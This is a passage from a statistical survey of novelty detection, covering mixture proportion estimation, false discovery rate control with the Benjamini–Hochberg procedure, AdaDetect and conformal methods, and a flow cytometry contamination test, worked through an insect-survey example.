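The second solution in the yes/no example violates the last condition. Kanamori and colleagues explain why such coincidences are rare for richer features. Independence in an a × b table imposes (a − 1)(b − 1) equations. With two components, the learner can adjust only one weight, so a coincidence is unlikely if there is more than one equation. A two-by-two table imposes only one equation, but adding a third category to either feature raises the number to two.

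If every component has an independent pair, the learner can identify all the components from the samples, but not which one is nominal. Using a clean nominal sample as one of the mixtures provides that information. If some components have no independent pair, the learner needs additional assumptions, such as irreducibility, to recover them.

The estimator minimizes the kernel distance between the joint distribution of the two features and the product of their separate distributions. Kanamori and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the sampling error in this distance is at most of order r²/√n for all permitted weights at once, where r is the largest permitted sum of the weights' absolute values. In the survey with a clean sample, P1 = 5PX − 4P0 at π = 0.2, so r must be at least 9. At π = 0.05, the weights are 20 and −19, so r must be at least 39, which makes the bound about 19 times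 as large. Their theory also covers features that are only approximately independent.

They point out that specimens held out from the estimation can reveal that a proposed component lacks the required independence. Irreducibility can't be checked this way, because any two samples with different distributions are compatible with exactly one irreducible novelty distribution, and more data can never contradict the assumption that this distribution is the true one.

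### Reporting a range instead of a number

A surveyor who cannot defend any of these assumptions can still report that π lies between π* and 1, which is between 20% and 100% for the four-cell stream. Even this wide range puts a lower bound on the detection rate. If a detector flags a larger share of the stream than of the clean sample, its detection rate is lowest at π = 1, where it equals the flagged share of the stream. The detector for cells 3 and 4 therefore catches at least 58% of the novelties.

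Partial knowledge can narrow the range of possible values for π. If s is now the highest probability of being ordinary anywhere in the stream, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues gives 1 − π = s(1 − π*). Irreducibility means that s = 1. The surveyor may only be willing to assume a lower bound on s, but this still gives an upper bound on π.

| Assumption about s | Upper limit for π | Lowest detection rate, cells 3 and 4 |
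|---|---|---|
| s = 100% | 20% | 90% |
| at least 95% | 24% | 83% |
| at least 90% | 28% | 79% |
| at least 75% | 40% | 70% |
| none | 100% | 58% |

If she is wrong by five percentage points about how certain the clearest ordinary specimens are, the upper limit for π rises by four points and the guaranteed detection rate falls by about seven points. The sizes of these changes depend on the detector and on π*. Even a small departure from certainty matters when novelties are rare. With π* = 2%, the same five-point error raises the upper limit to 6.9%, more than three times the original estimate.

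With finite samples, the 2010 lower confidence bound can replace π* at the lower end of the range without any assumption about the novelties. The upper end is harder because no general method can bound π* from above. The surveyor can avoid this difficulty by making her assumption about a specific region. Suppose a taxonomist is sure that at least 75% of the stream's cell 1 specimens are ordinary. Then 1 − π is at least 0.75 times the ratio PX/P0 in that cell, and the surveyor can estimate this ratio with a known margin of error. With 10,000 specimens in each sample, the upper limit for π is about 45%.

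She can use this limit in the 2018 threshold algorithm. With a detection target of 90%, the algorithm would flag every specimen, because passing cell 1 would give an estimated miss rate of about 11%. With a target of 85%, it could pass cell 1 and would flag 80% of the ordinary insects.

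## 2004–2024: Limiting false discoveries among the flagged points

To meet the 2018 detection guarantee, a surveyor may have to flag most of the ordinary insects, and a taxonomist then has to check them all. If checking is expensive, the surveyor may prefer to limit the share of flagged insects that are ordinary. Statisticians had studied how to limit such false discoveries since the 1990s, when testing thousands of hypotheses at once. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a standard version of this testing problem is a special case of learning from a clean and an unlabeled sample.

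### The false discovery rate

The false discovery proportion (FDP) of a detector is the share of its flagged specimens that are ordinary, or zero if it flags nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected value of the FDP.

Limiting the false alarm rate does not limit the FDR. For the detector that caught 95% of 100 novelties among 2,000 specimens, a false alarm rate of 10% meant an FDP of 67%. To reduce the FDP to 10% without losing detections, the surveyor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. If half of the specimens were novel, a rate of about 11% would be low enough. She does not know π, so she cannot choose the right false alarm rate in advance.

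In a stream without novelties, every alarm is false, so the FDP is 1 whenever the detector flags anything. An FDR limit of 10% therefore limits the chance of any alarm to 10%.

### Testing many hypotheses

Geneticists may compare the activity of 40,000 genes under two conditions. For each gene, they test the hypothesis that its activity is the same in both and compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. The p-values of true hypotheses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If no gene's activity differed between the conditions, rejecting every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05 would therefore produce about 2,000 false discoveries.

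Genovese and Wasserman (2004), in *A stochastic process approach to false discovery control*, model the p-values as draws from

G = (1 − π)U + πF,

where U is the uniform distribution, π is the probability that a hypothesis is false, and F is the distribution of p-values from false hypotheses. This is the mixture formula with P0 = U, P1 = F and PX = G. The task is simpler than the stream survey because the learner knows P0 exactly and considers only detectors that flag p-values up to some threshold.

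About nt of n true hypotheses have p-values below a threshold t. Dividing nt by the number of p-values that actually fall below t gives a cautious estimate of the FDP. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags as many hypotheses as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α:

1. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most αi/n.
3. Reject the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values.

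If the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most (1 − π)α. This bound is below α because the procedure estimates the number of false discoveries as if all n hypotheses were true.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that researchers often have only a reference sample, not the exact null distribution. Flagging small p-values can also be a poor rule. Suppose ordinary lengths follow N(0, 1) and novel lengths have the same mean but half the standard deviation. A two-sided p-value is small only for lengths far from the mean, where novel lengths are rare, so flagging p-values below 0.05 would catch fewer than one novelty in 10,000.

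### Purity and the share of true hypotheses

The density of U is 1, so the likelihood ratio h1/h0 of a p-value is the density of F. Genovese and Wasserman call F pure if the essential infimum of this density is zero, which is the condition for irreducibility. Estimating the share of true hypotheses is mixture proportion estimation with unknown weight 1 − π.

The choice of test can determine whether F is pure. If ordinary measurements follow N(0, 1) and novel ones follow N(2, 1), one-sided p-values, which are small for large measurements, are pure. Two-sided p-values ignore the sign of the measurement, and their density under F never falls below e^(−2), or 0.135, so π* is only 0.173 when π = 0.2. The gap between π* and π shrinks quickly as each p-value uses more measurements. If each came from the average of four, the lowest density would be e^(−8), or 0.0003. Genovese and Wasserman add that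 someone who knows the distributions are normal can recover π even from impure p-values.

John Storey's common estimator of 1 − π divides the share of p-values above some cutoff by the share expected if every hypothesis were true. It tends to overestimate because some false hypotheses also have large p-values. Running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level α divided by this estimate, instead of α, gives more discoveries when many hypotheses are false.

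According to *Dynamic adaptive procedures that control the false discovery rate* (2017), such methods control the FDR only conservatively because of impurity. Under the mixture model, the FDR is at most α times the highest probability that a hypothesis is true when its p-value exceeds the cutoff. In the four-cell stream with π = 0.4, the probability of being ordinary is at most 75%, so a nominal limit of 10% would keep the FDR at or below 7.5%. Underestimating the share of novelties therefore reduces the number of discoveries but keeps the FDR within the limit. Under the 2018 detection guarantee, the same mistake leads to too many missed novelties.

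### A bound for any set of detectors

Blanchard and colleagues bound the false discoveries of general detectors in their Proposition 12. They start from the marginal FDR, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. For a fixed detector this equals one minus its precision:

mFDR(f) = (1 − π)R0(f) / PX(f = 1).

Replacing each quantity with its least favorable value gives

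mFDR(f) ≤ [R̂0(f) + ε_m](1 − π̂⁻) / [1 − R̂X(f) − ε_n],

where π̂⁻ is the lower confidence bound on π and ε_m and ε_n are the sampling margins. A similar bound covers the FDP in the surveyor's own stream sample:

FDP(f) ≤ {[R̂0(f) + ε_m](1 − π̂⁻) + ε_n} / [1 − R̂X(f)].

Each bound holds for all detectors in the set at once, with probability at least (1 − δ)², so the surveyor can compare the bounds before choosing a detector. The next table shows the first bound for the four-cell example with π = 0.2, using the same 95% margins and assuming that the observed shares equal the true ones.

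| Specimens in each sample | Flag cell 4 | Flag cells 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 69% |

Neither bound requires irreducibility, because π̂⁻ is a valid lower bound without it. But some FDR limits are impossible to meet. Suppose novel lengths have the same mean as ordinary ones and half the standard deviation, and π = 0.2. Even at the mean, where a specimen is most likely to be novel, it is ordinary with probability 67%, so no detector can have a marginal FDR below that. These novelties are irreducible, so unlimited data would be enough to determine exactly how many there are, but not which specimens they are. A low FDR requires a region where ordinary specimens are scarce relative to novel ones, and irreducibility does not guarantee one.

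### AdaDetect

The margins in Proposition 12 make its bounds loose in small samples. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, avoid them by comparing ranks. Their procedure, AdaDetect, has five steps:

1. Split the clean sample into a training part and a held-out part of ℓ specimens.
2. Pool the held-out part with the n stream specimens, and train a classifier to separate the training part from this pool.
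3. Score each specimen in the pool by its estimated probability of belonging to the pool.
4. Give each stream specimen the p-value (1 + number of held-out specimens with a higher score)/(ℓ + 1).
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values.

Suppose the surveyor has 19 held-out specimens and 10 stream specimens, and sets α = 0.2. The table shows the six stream specimens with the highest scores.

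| Stream specimen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out specimens with higher scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| p-value | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Limit αi/n | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The other four have p-values of 0.50 or more, well above their limits. Specimen 3 is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the procedure flags specimens 1 to 3, even though the p-values of the first two exceed their limits. If specimen 5 also had only one held-out specimen above it, its p-value would be 0.10, exactly its limit, and the procedure would flag five specimens.

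### Why the limit holds for any novelties

Ordinary stream specimens and held-out specimens come from the same distribution, and the classifier is trained without information about which members of the pool came from the stream. The ordinary stream specimens and the held-out specimens are therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping them does not change the probability of the data. An ordinary stream specimen is equally likely to take any of the ℓ + 1 ranks among itself and the held-out specimens. In the example, its p-value is 0.05 with probability one in twenty, however poor the classifier. A classifier trained instead to separate stream specimens from all the clean ones could memorize the stream specimens and give even the ordinary ones high scores, making their p-values too small.

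All the p-values use the same held-out specimens, so they are not independent. Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values have a form of positive dependence under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR. The FDR is at most α(1 − π), where π is the actual share of novelties in the stream sample. This bound holds for any sample sizes, provided that no scores tie. With only four body types, scores will tie, but the surveyor could break the ties at random.

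The argument does not involve P1, so it needs neither irreducibility nor an estimate of π. Each novelty can come from a different distribution, which the 2018 detection guarantee does not allow. Marandon and colleagues also prove that the FDR stays at or below α if the procedure uses Storey's estimate of the share of ordinary points.

The guarantee does not cover how many novelties the surveyor will find. Even a classifier that gives random scores satisfies it, usually by flagging nothing.

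### How many novelties it finds

As in 2010, any increasing function of the likelihood ratio is a best possible score. Pooling leaves the ideal ranking unchanged but dilutes the novelties, which makes the ranking harder to learn. If ℓ = n and π = 0.2, only 10% of the pool is novel.

A small held-out part causes a different problem, because no p-value can be below 1/(ℓ + 1). To flag r specimens, the surveyor needs ℓ + 1 to be at least n/(αr). With 2,000 stream specimens and α = 0.1, ℓ + 1 must be at least 200 if 100 specimens stand out, but at least 20,000 if only one does. Marandon and colleagues recommend ℓ = n when the clean sample is at least as large as the stream sample.

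They tested AdaDetect on six data sets, with 5,000 clean points and 1,000 test points, 100 of which were novelties. They held out 1,000 of the clean points and set α = 0.1. The table shows the average share of novelties detected over 100 runs. The one-class method computes p-values in the same way but learns its scores from clean data alone.

| Data set | One-class, Isolation Forest | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, neural network | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
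|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 76% | 85% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 52% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 11% | 40% |
| MNIST | 0% | 3% | 1% | 52% |

The average FDP was at most 10% for every method, consistent with the theoretical limit of 9% given the variation between runs. Detection depended heavily on the classifier. On MNIST, the task was to find handwritten 9s among 4s. AdaDetect detected 93% of the 9s when it used a convolutional network, a type designed for images. A one-class method that also used a convolutional network detected only 3%, so most of the gain came from using the unlabeled data.

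When novelties are very rare, a one-class score may work better because the classifier has too few novelties to learn from. Marandon and colleagues suggest using the data to choose among several scores. The learner runs the procedure once with each score, using part of the clean training data in place of the held-out part and treating the rest of the pool as test points. It then keeps the score that gives the most discoveries. This preserves the FDR limit because the choice does not depend on which points in the pool came from the stream.

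### Random splits and imperfect clean samples

AdaDetect's discoveries depend on how the clean sample is split, so a researcher could try many splits and report the most favorable one. In *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values*, Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023) average the evidence over many splits using e-values, nonnegative numbers that have a mean of at most 1 for ordinary specimens and tend to be larger for novelties. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so the FDR limit still holds, but specimens that stand out in only a few splits no longer count as discoveries.

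Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, remove the split. They train a one-class model on all the clean and test points and compare each test point with the whole clean sample. In simulations with 150 clean points, 50 measurements per point and 20% or 40% novelties, their method detected the most novelties and AdaDetect the fewest. These simulations favored one-class scores because the novelties differed from ordinary points only in being more spread out. When the clean sample was 2,000 harmless prompts to language models, their method generally found more of the malicious prompts than one-class methods that split the sample.

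All these guarantees fail if the ordinary specimens in the two samples have different distributions. A surveyor who knows what share of the ordinary insects in each sample are mayflies can correct for the surplus mayflies by giving each clean mayfly a weight of 3.3 and every other clean insect a weight of 0.74. Lee and colleagues prove that their e-values still control the FDR if the weights are correct. Weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires. *Almost Controlled* (2026) shows that the procedure's FDR with weighted p-values is at most α(1 − π) times a factor that measures how much more often ordinary specimens receive small p-values than they should.

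Unrecognized novelties in the clean sample are less dangerous. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that they usually make the tests too cautious. In the example with 19 held-out specimens, replacing the lowest-scoring one with a novelty that outranks every stream specimen would raise all the p-values by 0.05, and the procedure would flag nothing. Discarding every suspicious specimen from the clean sample is risky because some are ordinary, and removing those makes the p-values too small. The paper instead uses a limited number of expert labels, such as 50, to decide which of them to remove.

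The FDR is also only an average, so the FDP in a particular survey can be well above α. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the FDP. These hold simultaneously, like those in Proposition 12, but are derived from the ranks of the scores.

### Testing for a known contaminant

Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, study how to detect only whether a blood sample contains any contaminants, given labeled examples of them. A flow cytometer measures 15 to 20 markers on each cell and can process more than 10,000 cells per second. Doctors may want to know whether a sample contains tumor cells, which are very rare in the early stages of cancer. Experts have already labeled such cells in other samples.

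If both densities are known, the test averages h1(x)/h0(x) − 1 over the cells. This average has expected value zero in an uncontaminated sample and πσ² in a contaminated one, where σ² is the mean of (h1/h0 − 1)² under P0. The smallest share π that the test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nσ²).

Suppose that 90% of tumor cells but only one in 1,000 ordinary cells fall in a certain region, and that a cell's exact position inside or outside the region gives no further information. In a sample of a million cells, about 120 tumor cells are enough for a test with a 5% false positive rate to detect the contamination 95% of the time. If the region contained one in ten ordinary cells, the test would need about 1,200 tumor cells. If it contained no ordinary cells, a single cell there would prove contamination.

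The densities are unknown, so Gaucher and colleagues estimate them with histograms. They set a minimum for each estimated probability, since dividing by a very small estimate of h0 would make the test unstable. An algorithm adapted from decision trees chooses bins in which the two kinds of cell differ strongly. The test's false positive rate has a guaranteed limit in finite samples. Without labeled contaminants, the task is the two-sample problem again.
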